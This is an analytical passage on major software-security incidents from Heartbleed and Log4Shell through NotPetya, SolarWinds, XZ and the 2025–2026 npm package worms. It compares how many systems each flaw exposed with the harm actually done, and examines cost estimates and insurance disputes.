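### Exposure and realised harm

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. Yet it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts predicted.

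Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. *Exposure* is the number of systems that a flaw opens to attack. *Realised harm* is the number that attackers enter, together with the damage they do there. The two were close in fast worms such as Slammer, but with library flaws realised harm can be much smaller than exposure. Durumeric and colleagues looked for Heartbleed attacks in traffic at two research laboratories, a computing centre and a decoy server. They saw none before the flaw was announced and nearly 6,000 attempts afterwards, about two-thirds of them from two services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable. Attackers got data out of 12 machines, not counting the decoy.

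Fast repair may explain part of the gap. The most popular websites had all fixed Heartbleed within two days, and the Board described the response to Log4Shell as one of the most intensive in the history of the field. But many organisations still hadn't fully patched Log4j seven months later, and fast repair cannot explain why attackers did so little to those organisations.

The variety of the surrounding software may have protected some servers that ran Log4j. Different products log different pieces of text, so an malicious expression that one product logs may never be logged by another. A firewall that blocks unexpected outgoing connections also stops the server from fetching the attacker's code. Perrow made the same argument about Windows. One of the larger waves of attacks on Log4j, in January 2022, targeted a single product, VMware Horizon, where a method that worked on one installation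 was likely to work on others.

Attackers also have limited time and their own aims. Someone who breaks in to steal data has to decide which victims are worth the effort, and criminals may have had more targets than they could use. Forscey and colleagues pointed out that many large incidents could have done more damage if an attacker had wanted them to. On this view, the gap between possible and actual damage depends on attackers' intentions and capacity, both of which can change quickly.

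A fourth possibility is that much of the harm went unseen. Heartbleed could leak a private key without leaving evidence. The Board found no authoritative source on Log4j attacks, and many organisations didn't record them, so its conclusion that exploitation was low rests partly on what security companies happened to notice.

Protecting systems from a software flaw takes a lot of work even if no one attacks them. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, about 18 years of work for one person.

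### React2Shell

React is an open-source library for building web pages. On 3 December 2025, its team and Meta disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a malicious web request. Rapid7 warned that applications could be vulnerable even if their developers had never directly used the faulty function. Many applications had the flaw because they used Next.js, a popular toolkit built on React.

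The flaw has so far resembled the earlier cases. Cybersecurity Dive reported that scans had found potentially vulnerable code at more than 165,000 internet addresses and 644,000 domains, when the security company Palo Alto Networks knew of just over 50 victim organisations. CyberScoop later put the number of victim organisations above 60 and cited Microsoft's count of several hundred compromised machines. In 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, described an automated campaign that had stolen passwords and keys from at least 766 machines.

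A much larger campaign in November 2026 stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 19,000 victims, according to CloudSEK's *React2Keys*. Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026) gives the number of victims as over 400 organisations. According to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), the 19,000 victims are machines belonging to at least 400 organisations. The main run began almost a year after the fix became available and lasted about ten days.

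The attacker's program checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes, so it could test a server within minutes of it going online. Exposure to an old flaw can grow as well as shrink, because people keep setting up new machines with old code. The attacker also left login keys on machines, and the keys still worked after the owners patched the flaw.

React2Keys supports two of the explanations for the earlier gap. CloudSEK learned the number of victims by getting into the attacker's systems and finding a log of the thefts. Without that log, the count would probably have been much lower, which fits the explanation that some harm goes unseen. The attacker also relied on AI to run much of the operation, which suggests that a shortage of skilled labour had held earlier attackers back. But automated attacks are much older than language models, and no published account of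 the campaign distinguishes what AI added from what ordinary scripts could have done.

The stolen credentials gave access to accounts with cloud, database, payment and AI services, and CloudSEK found that the attackers used what they had stolen for further attacks. A flaw in a shared library can thus lead to break-ins at services that don't use the library.

### Log4j after five years

It is unclear how many systems still run a vulnerable copy of Log4j, and the number of attempted attacks is a poor indicator. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) traced roughly three-fifths of the apparent Log4Shell attacks in one week of August 2026 to a commercial service that scans for flaws.

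Some vulnerable copies remain. In October 2026 an intruder used a five-year-old flaw to reach servers that held 6.8 million documents, according to *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that lists Log4Shell among its subjects. Investigators had not found signs of mass copying. As is usual, the attacker could reach more than anyone can prove was taken. The case fits the Board's forecast of a long-lived flaw.

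### Flaws that AI finds

Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years and Log4Shell for eight, largely because thorough expert review was scarce. AI systems have made such review much cheaper. *Java4Shell* (Arntz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers used AI to find the flaw of that name in the Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs. The researchers used the flaw to take over Jira and Keycloak, two widely used business programs, without a password.

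CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) explains who was exposed. The Java builds from several suppliers all had the flaw, so switching suppliers gave no protection. Standard copies of the older Java 8 and 11 were safe, as were servers with ARM processors, since the flaw depended on a feature of recent Intel and AMD chips. To find out whether they were exposed, owners had to know which Java runtime each product contained and which processor it ran on. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) describes this search, from the packaged software to the machine, and where automatic scanners stop.

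Oracle, which develops Java, released a fix on 17 November. Two days later, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempted attacks but no confirmed success. CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation on 30 November, and noted that the flaw was much harder to exploit than it first appeared. This is a good result for defenders, but two weeks is too short to judge a flaw, since the largest known React2Shell campaign came after eleven months.

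Discoveries like this seem to be getting more common. The website *2 Shell 2 Furious*, which lists flaws with names in the style of Log4Shell, has five from 2014 through 2025 and eight from July to October 2026, several of which it credits to AI. The list is weak evidence of a trend, because it also reflects a fashion for dramatic names, and some of the flaws are in single products rather than shared libraries.

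The number of published attack methods has risen too. Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck reviewed over 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and 17,800 by mid-August 2026, a pace about 40% higher. AI accounts for much of the growth. Many of the new postings are fake or contain no working code, but defenders still have to check them. Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* discusses one such report from 2026, about a supposed new way to run code through Log4j, and distinguishes what is technically possible from what threatens real systems.

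For a shared library, finding a flaw early has a large benefit, since one repair can serve every user. But each announcement also tells attackers where to look, and the repair must still pass through maintainers, product makers and owners. If researchers announce λ serious flaws a year in the software an organisation uses, and it takes an average of W years to patch each one, then at any moment it has on average

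L = λW

known flaws that it hasn't yet patched. With 12 flaws a year and a month to patch each, L is 1. If AI triples the number of announced flaws, L rises to 3, unless the organisation cuts its patching time to about ten days. The rise may be temporary, because old code contains a limited number of flaws and each repair removes one. Meanwhile, organisations that can't find the libraries inside their own products will fall further behind.

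## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

The danger of slow patching had been clear since 2017, when two attacks exploited the same flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers in an organisation. The US National Security Agency had developed a tool, EternalBlue, that used the flaw to take over machines. Microsoft released a patch in March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool. WannaCry used it on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. The patch protected a machine against WannaCry, but NotPetya could take over patched machines too, and it spread much further inside the companies it entered.

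### WannaCry and the English health service

WannaCry was *ransomware*, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them, in this case $300 in bitcoin. It was also a worm, like Code Red. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling gives the more usual figure of 150 countries and attributes the worm's reach to the Windows monoculture.

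Before locking any files, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher registered it on the evening of 12 May, and WannaCry then stopped locking machines. In December, the White House blamed North Korea, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

The audit of the National Health Service (NHS) in England is the best account of what the worm did to one large organisation. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. At 34 of them it locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, although a few had some infected devices. Some of these trusts shut down their e-mail as a precaution because central advice came too late. Others disconnected from the network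 that joins all NHS sites, or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. More than half of the affected trusts therefore suffered mainly because they were connected to others, or because they cut those connections. The worm also infected 595 general practices and eight other organisations.

NHS officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, a count that left out repeat outpatient visits. They used the normal ratio of follow-up visits to first visits to estimate a total of 19,494, so nearly two-thirds of the often-quoted figure of 19,000 is inferred. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled, and five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and officials said no organisation had paid the ransom. The NHS had not calculated what the disruption cost.

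Trusts that had switched off their e-mail could not receive instructions, as had happened at some sites in 1988. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

Obsolete software was only a small part of the problem. About 5% of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched regularly, but more than 90% of devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. On 17 March and again on 28 April, the NHS's technology agency had asked trusts to install it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the patch. Properly managed firewalls would also have kept the worm out, even where a trust had not installed the patch.

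None of the 88 trusts the agency inspected before the attack had passed, so poor security was too common to explain which trusts the worm infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England. NHS England believes the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher registered the address. Larger trusts were also more likely to be infected. Of the 34, 23 had more staff than the median trust, as expected of a worm that spreads by itself through large Windows networks. The number of victims therefore depended partly on how soon an outsider happened to register the address, so it is a poor measure of how many trusts were vulnerable.

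### NotPetya inside company networks

NotPetya started in Ukraine with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies there used to send tax data to the government. According to the appeal ruling on Merck's insurance claim, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023), the attackers had access to the source code and update system of M.E.Doc's maker by mid-April 2017. They added a backdoor to the program's updates, which customers' servers downloaded automatically. Other attackers later used software updates in the same way against customers of the software company SolarWinds. The British and American governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018.

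Once inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue against unpatched machines, and it used a tool called Mimikatz to find administrators' passwords in the memory of machines it had already infected. With these passwords, it could log in to other computers as an administrator, even if they were patched. In *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve study, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) describe this combination as the reason patched computers were compromised.

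An example shows how much the second method matters. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and has patched 99% of them. A worm that relies on the flaw alone can infect only the other 100. Now suppose that one computer in 50 has a password in its memory that works on every machine in the company. The chance that at least one of the 100 unpatched computers has such a password is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, and if one does, the worm can infect all 10,000. To bring the chance below 10%, the company could leave no more than five computers unpatched. It would probably be easier to make sure that no single password works everywhere.

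NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not kept track of the decryption keys, so victims who paid could not expect to get their files back. It was meant to paralyse Ukrainian organisations, but it also entered multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices and spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft.

The American drug company Merck received the malicious update through one server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. Going from one infected machine to 10,000 takes just over 13 doublings, so the number doubled about every seven seconds, roughly as fast as Slammer spread on the open internet. The attack interrupted manufacturing, research and sales, and Merck could not supply some of the vaccines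 that American health authorities had ordered. Merck reported costs of about $670 million for 2017.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey lost their computers, phones and gate system, and workers went back to paper. Maersk kept about 80% of its normal volume moving by hand, but it lost around $300 million. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, and Crosignani and colleagues note that its systems were not fully integrated. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that links inside a company determined how far the damage went.

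| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The Windows flaw | An update to M.E.Doc |
| Way of spreading | The Windows flaw | The same flaw and stolen passwords |
| Could it take over patched machines? | No | Yes |
| Reported reach | More than 200,000 computers in 100 to 150 countries | Hundreds of organisations in at least 64 countries |
| Usual cost estimate | $8 billion | $10 billion |

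### Losses passed on to customers

Companies that NotPetya never infected also lost money, because they depended on companies whose operations it had halted. Crosignani and colleagues studied this real shock, while Welburn and other RAND researchers traced a hypothetical one through the American economy.

Researchers searched company filings and about 4,500 newspaper articles for listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly, and found eight with usable data, including Merck, Maersk and FedEx. They then used a commercial database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those firms. For comparison, they used the accounts of 15,781 companies from 2014 to 2018.

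The study compares each customer with similar firms that did not buy from any of the eight. Of two American makers of medical equipment, for example, one might ship its goods with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If their profits moved together until 2016 and then diverged, the attack is a plausible cause. The equation is

Y_ijt = α + β(Post_t × Affected_i) + ξ_i + η_jt + ε_ijt,

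where Y is the profit of firm *i* in year *t*, before interest and tax, as a share of its assets. Post is 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 before, and Affected is 1 for customers of the eight firms. The term ξ allows for lasting differences between firms, and η for anything that affected all firms of the same industry, country and size group *j* in a given year. That leaves β as the extra change among the customers.

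The estimate of β was −0.013, so customers' profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of assets compared with similar firms, about a quarter of the median firm's profit rate. Profits fell by 2.9 points among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the industry of the firm NotPetya hit, but did not fall measurably among those with five or more. This pattern is consistent with the missing deliveries having caused the losses. Suppliers of the eight firms showed no significant loss, perhaps because they could still deliver or sell elsewhere.

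The damage also seems to have stopped with the direct customers, since their own customers showed no effect. The direct customers had what Perrow calls slack. They drew on cash and bank credit lines and did not cut jobs or investment. Many soon found additional suppliers, and in 2018 they became more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them.

Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight firms reported. The dollar figure is much less reliable than the comparison behind it. The averages in the study imply that the customers together earned about $558 billion a year on assets of about $9.1 trillion. The researchers appear to have reached $7.3 billion by taking 1.3% of the profits. But the 1.3% is β, which is a share of assets, and 1.3% of the assets would be about $118 billion a year. That can't be right either, because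 it is more than ten times the usual estimate for the whole attack. The equation weights small and large firms equally, but the largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets, so the average effect is a poor guide to total dollars.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for β of about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. If unaffected rivals took over some of the customers' sales, the comparison exaggerates the loss to the economy as a whole. Some customers may also have had unreported infections of their own. In a conference discussion of the study, also titled *Pirates without Borders*, Gofman (2020) lists computer links between trading partners as a way for damage to spread, separate from lost sales and trade credit.

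The study is nevertheless the best direct evidence that interconnection enlarges an incident. It shows that firms with no reported infection still had losses where substitutes were scarce. The fourfold multiplier is too fragile to apply to other incidents.

### Where the $10 billion comes from

Nearly every account puts the total cost of NotPetya at $10 billion. Bateman (2020), in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance*, credits the figure to PCS, the insurance industry's leading loss-estimating service, and also cites a 2018 Wired article by Andy Greenberg. Greenberg's source was a White House assessment, which a former homeland security adviser confirmed to him. The White House had publicly said only "billions of dollars", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018).

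No published list of losses comes near $10 billion. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, added up the known losses in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative and reached $4.9 billion. He assumed that companies that had published no figure had lost very little, but he accepted the $10 billion total. That assumption and that total can hardly both be right, unless customers and others outside the list lost the rest.

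Even the known losses are uncertain. Johansmeyer counts $1 billion for FedEx and about $1.7 billion for Merck, while Crosignani and colleagues count $400 million and $670 million. Using their figures would reduce his total to about $3.3 billion. The estimates differ partly because he uses Merck's insurance losses and they use the costs Merck reported for 2017. An early count in the Washington Free Beacon's *White House* put the cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion. Direct losses appear to have come to several billion dollars, and a total of $10 billion is possible if it includes a good deal of indirect loss. The White House also called NotPetya the costliest cyberattack in history, but Johansmeyer disputes this in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*.

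Where most of the damage occurred also depends on how it is measured. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET for the claim that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Johansmeyer cites ESET for a similar share of infections, 75%, but puts Ukraine's losses at no more than $560 million, under 6% of the $10 billion. A few multinationals suffered most of the financial losses.

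The $8 billion estimate for WannaCry is weaker still. Bateman takes it from a report dated 23 May 2017, eleven days after the attack. Divided among 200,000 computers, it comes to $40,000 each. NotPetya stopped much of Maersk's and Merck's business, yet Maersk lost about $6,000 for each machine it reinstalled and Merck about $17,000 for each infected machine. WannaCry also imposed costs on organisations it never infected, including some in the NHS, but those costs would have to be very large to account for the difference.

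### Merck's insurers and the war exclusion

Insurers covered about $3 billion of NotPetya's cost, by Bateman's figures. Some $2.7 billion of this fell on ordinary property and similar policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The industry calls this *silent cyber* cover. The insurers had collected little or no premium for the risk, and the claims arrived together, as in Böhme and colleagues' model of a common event.

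Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. Most of its insurers refused to pay for NotPetya, citing a clause that excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Merck sued in August 2018. Many of the insurers settled, and eight were left by the time of the appeal, with about $700 million in dispute.

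The eight insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The appeals court rejected this in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action. It found that courts had never applied such exclusions outside a clear war or concerted military action. An attack on a company that sold accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it, so the court did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. The trial judge had also said that insurers knew about cyberattacks by states and could have changed their wording, but had not.

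New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The appeals ruling therefore stands, but it interprets a clause that insurers were already replacing.

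In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, told its insurers to change their stand-alone cyber policies. From 31 March 2023, new and renewed policies had to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, whether or not there is a war. They also had to set out how the parties would decide which state was responsible. Under this wording, a dispute over another attack like NotPetya would depend on who launched it and how badly it damaged a state, and either could take years to establish.

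Bateman argued in 2020 that war exclusions use war as a crude substitute for insurers' real fear, a very large number of claims from one event. He proposed one exclusion for catastrophes, based on the size and nature of the losses regardless of who caused them. A second, much narrower exclusion would apply to cyber losses in places where armed fighting is under way. The catastrophe exclusion could apply even to an accidental malfunction, which can produce as many simultaneous claims as an attack.

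## Supply-chain compromises, from SolarWinds to the package worms of 2026

NotPetya's makers reached companies around the world by tampering with the updates of one accounting program. This was a *supply-chain compromise*, an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier's software or service. The attacker doesn't have to break into each victim separately, and customers have usually already let the supplier past their defences by installing its updates automatically, giving its tools administrator privileges or storing their data on its machines.

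Attackers can alter a vendor's update before customers receive it, as in the SolarWinds case of 2020. They can also exploit a flaw in genuine software that handles many organisations' computers or files, as with Kaseya and MOVEit. Or they can take over an open-source package that other programs install, which is how the worms of 2025 and 2026 spread.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In September 2019, intruders in the company's network began testing whether they could add code to Orion unnoticed. They put a small program on the build machine, which turned the programmers' source code into the finished product. Whenever the machine built Orion, the intruders' program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor and afterwards put the original back, so the programmers saw nothing wrong in their code.

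SolarWinds then added its digital signature, which correctly showed customers that the update came from SolarWinds and had not changed since signing. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) treats the case as a sign of how much risk lies in update systems that customers trust.

The malicious update was available from March 2020. SolarWinds told American regulators that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks on each affected network and then sent the network's name to the attackers, who decided whether to go further. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had broken into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

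That is about 0.6% of the organisations that installed the update. The true share may be lower, because the attackers also used other ways to get in. The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency estimated in January 2021 that about 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the attack, and spies have good reason to be selective. If each organisation they enter has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that none of 109 notices is 0.99^109, or about one in three. For 18,000 organisations, it is practically zero. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the backdoor in December 2020, was one of the organisations the attackers had chosen to enter.

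The 18,000 figure therefore measures exposure, as the counts of servers with Heartbleed did, while about 109 is much closer to the actual harm. Organisations that the attackers ignored still had to disconnect Orion and search their networks, but they lost no data as far as anyone knows. Nothing in the software prevented the attackers from harming more organisations. NotPetya's makers had the same kind of access through M.E.Doc and used it to destroy whatever they could reach.

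### Kaseya and MOVEit

Kaseya makes VSA, a tool that IT service companies use to manage their clients' computers remotely. On 2 July 2021, the ransomware gang REvil exploited a flaw in VSA servers that some of these companies ran themselves. Dutch researchers had reported the flaw in April, and Kaseya was still working on a fix. A VSA server can install software on every computer it manages, and REvil used this ability to install ransomware.

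Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served. One of the worst hit was Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain that had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier of its tills used VSA. REvil claimed to have locked more than a million computers. That is hard to reconcile with Kaseya's figure, because a million computers in 1,500 businesses would be about 670 each, and Kaseya described most of the businesses as small, such as dental practices and restaurants. The gang had a reason to exaggerate, since it was demanding $70 million for a key to unlock everything.

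Kaseya estimated that its customers managed computers for at least 800,000 small businesses, so REvil reached less than 0.2% of them. The SolarWinds attackers had limited their attack by choice, but REvil reached so few because it could get at only some of the servers and because, within hours, Kaseya had shut down its own hosted service and told customers to switch off their own servers.

MOVEit Transfer is a program for sending large or confidential files. In late May 2023 the Cl0p gang used a previously unknown flaw in it to copy files from servers around the world, and then threatened to publish them. The antivirus company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and 90 million people affected, based on official notices, company statements and Cl0p's own list.

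Scans at the time found about 2,500 MOVEit servers on the open internet, fewer than the number of victims, because one server often held files from many organisations. The National Student Clearinghouse, which keeps records for American colleges, lost data belonging to nearly 900 of them. Counting this as one victim instead of nearly 900 cuts the total by about a third. The count of people affected may be too high, because someone whose pension and college records were both stolen may be counted twice, or too low, because many organisations never said how many people's data they had lost. Estimates of the cost differ even more.

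### The XZ backdoor

Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, an open-source package for compressing files. One unpaid volunteer had maintained it for years. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a second maintainer and was soon preparing the releases.

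In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like damaged archives for testing XZ. A changed build script, present in the release but missing from the public source code, extracted the malicious code and built it into XZ. The backdoor targeted the program that handles remote logins on Linux servers. That program doesn't need XZ, but several Linux distributions had linked it to another component that does. Anyone with the attackers' secret key could have run commands on such a server without a password.

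Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database in March when he noticed that remote logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and used too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had entered several test versions of Linux, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has reported a break-in through it.

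Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, the XZ attackers were caught before their backdoor reached many systems, even though they had spent more than two years on it. But Freund found the backdoor largely because it was slow, so the case is weak evidence that the open-source community would catch the next one.

### How package worms spread

JavaScript programmers publish and download packages through npm, a registry owned by GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's open-source code. To publish a new version of a package, a maintainer needs a credential, such as a password or an access token. Many developers' computers and automated build servers store these tokens and also install other people's packages.

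A package worm spreads through developers who both install and publish packages. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm runs and searches the machine for credentials. If it finds an npm token, it looks up which packages the token's owner may publish, adds itself to each one and releases the result as a new version. Some of the people who install those versions also publish packages, and the worm repeats the process with their tokens. Microsoft describes these steps in its account of ChainDrop, the worm of August 2026.

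Such a worm spreads through the dependencies between programs, not by scanning the internet for addresses as Code Red did. It needs no programming error in its victims' software. Its growth rate depends on how many other publishers install each infected package before somebody removes it.

### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

On 8 September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer with a fake e-mail and hijacked 18 very popular npm packages. The added code only tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments, and by early counts it stole about $1,000 or less. A researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the attack could easily have been much worse, and another credited a response within hours for limiting the damage.

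The first big package worm appeared a week later. Its makers named it Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in *Dune*. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* puts its size at more than 180 packages, but GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500. One possible reason is that some trackers count each version of a package separately.

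A second version followed in November and reached 796 packages with more than 20 million downloads a week, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It was programmed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, but how often it did so is unknown.

In May 2026 a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud entered packages from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, and from the French AI company Mistral. The news site daily.dev lists 169 affected packages and 373 versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that, in the same month, people who claimed to belong to a criminal group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it.

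The ChainDrop worm began with keyv, a data-storage package that other programs use about 150 million times a week. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reconstructs the morning of 4 August. Attackers who controlled the maintainer's GitHub account changed keyv's source code at 9.02 UTC. They added a test that made the malicious code look like an intended feature, then deleted the test 21 minutes later. At 9.35 the project's own release system published the infected version, and ten more of the maintainer's packages followed. Someone reported the problem at 10.17, and npm withdrew the infected keyv at about 11.15, 100 minutes after its release. By 13.20 the worm had republished itself in 433 packages belonging to other people.

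### Four hundred packages, or thirteen hundred

Reports of ChainDrop's size differ by a factor of three or more.

| Source | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | more than 400 | not given |
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 |
| Integrity360 (2026) | 452 | 2,251 |
| Aikido, a security company, quoted by TechRadar | 868 | 1,381 |
| TechRadar's headline | over 1,300 | not given |

The largest reported package count is a mistake, because TechRadar's headline counts versions as packages. The article itself quotes Aikido's figure of 868 packages in 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) correctly describes the 1,300 as package versions. The figures of around 400 are consistent with the figure of 444, since they are rounded or come from earlier in the day.

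Aikido's count is harder to explain because it has nearly twice as many packages as Likhith's but far fewer versions, and a later count of the same outbreak should have more of both. The two companies must have used different rules for what belonged to the outbreak or for which versions to count. The evidence supports a range of about 440 to 870 packages.

Neither end of that range is a good measure of the number of victims. In Likhith's list, three groups of packages, each published under one name, account for 293 of the 433 that the worm infected by itself. A company that publishes 141 packages adds 141 to the count, though the worm may have needed only one of the company's tokens. More than a dozen organisations in all had packages infected.

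The most repeated figure, two billion installations a month, is the sum of the usual monthly downloads of all the infected packages, as in Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. Most of it comes from three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache. One installation of ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, typically downloads all three and so counts three times. Automated build servers also download the same packages repeatedly.

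Most importantly, the two billion figure covers a whole month and every version, clean or infected. At its normal rate of 153.7 million downloads a week, keyv would get about 1.5 million in 100 minutes. Even that is far too high an estimate for the infected version, which was numbered 6.0.0, because projects that ask for version 5 normally accept newer releases of version 5 but not version 6. Many projects also fix the exact version they use.

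The directly observed counts are much smaller. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, saw ChainDrop run in ten separate environments. It also found 453 public collections of what looked like stolen data, all in five GitHub accounts. These counts are minimums, because Unit 42 sees mainly its own customers' machines and the worm sent most of the data it stole, encrypted, to the attackers' server. Probably well over ten organisations lost credentials, but there is no good estimate of the number.

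### What the thefts led to

The damage from stolen credentials can come months after the theft. In December 2025, thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets. The company said they had probably got the keys to its browser extension through the Shai-Hulud outbreak the month before. In September 2026, the security company CrowdSec reported that somebody had copied about 170 of its private code repositories. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026) links the theft to a former employee's token and the TanStack attack in May.

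The campaign that caused the largest measured harm began with a stolen token rather than a worm. In late February 2026 TeamPCP took the token from Aqua Security, whose free program Trivy checks software for known flaws. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). On 19 March the group released a malicious version of Trivy, which ran inside thousands of automated build systems. Victims included GitHub and the European Commission.

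One of the programs that used Trivy was LiteLLM, which lets software switch between language models from different companies. TeamPCP used credentials from LiteLLM's build system to publish two malicious versions on 24 March, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. In August the security company CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that the number of organisations measures possible exposure, not victims. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* misreports the 434,000 files as 434,000 compromised build systems. It also reports that an independent researcher found some of the stolen keys still working nearly five months after the theft.

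Investigators estimate that the whole campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. These totals cover several attacks, so they overstate the size of any single incident. The number of organisations affected is also uncertain. Otto reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations, but the FBI official he quotes qualified the figure with "potentially". Australian police, who charged two alleged members in August, spoke of thousands of businesses. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) calls the campaign the longest series of supply-chain attacks ever.

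On these figures, the Trivy and LiteLLM thefts did far more known damage than ChainDrop, although ChainDrop infected many more packages. Time may explain part of the difference, because by early December only four months had passed since the ChainDrop credentials were stolen.

### What each defence would have stopped

| Defence | SolarWinds | Kaseya and MOVEit | XZ | ChainDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
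| Signed builds | No | No | Partly | Not the first 11 packages |
| Component lists | Only to find copies | Rarely | Only to find copies | Only to find copies |
| Three-day delay before installing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second approval for each release | No | No | No | Yes, if switched on |

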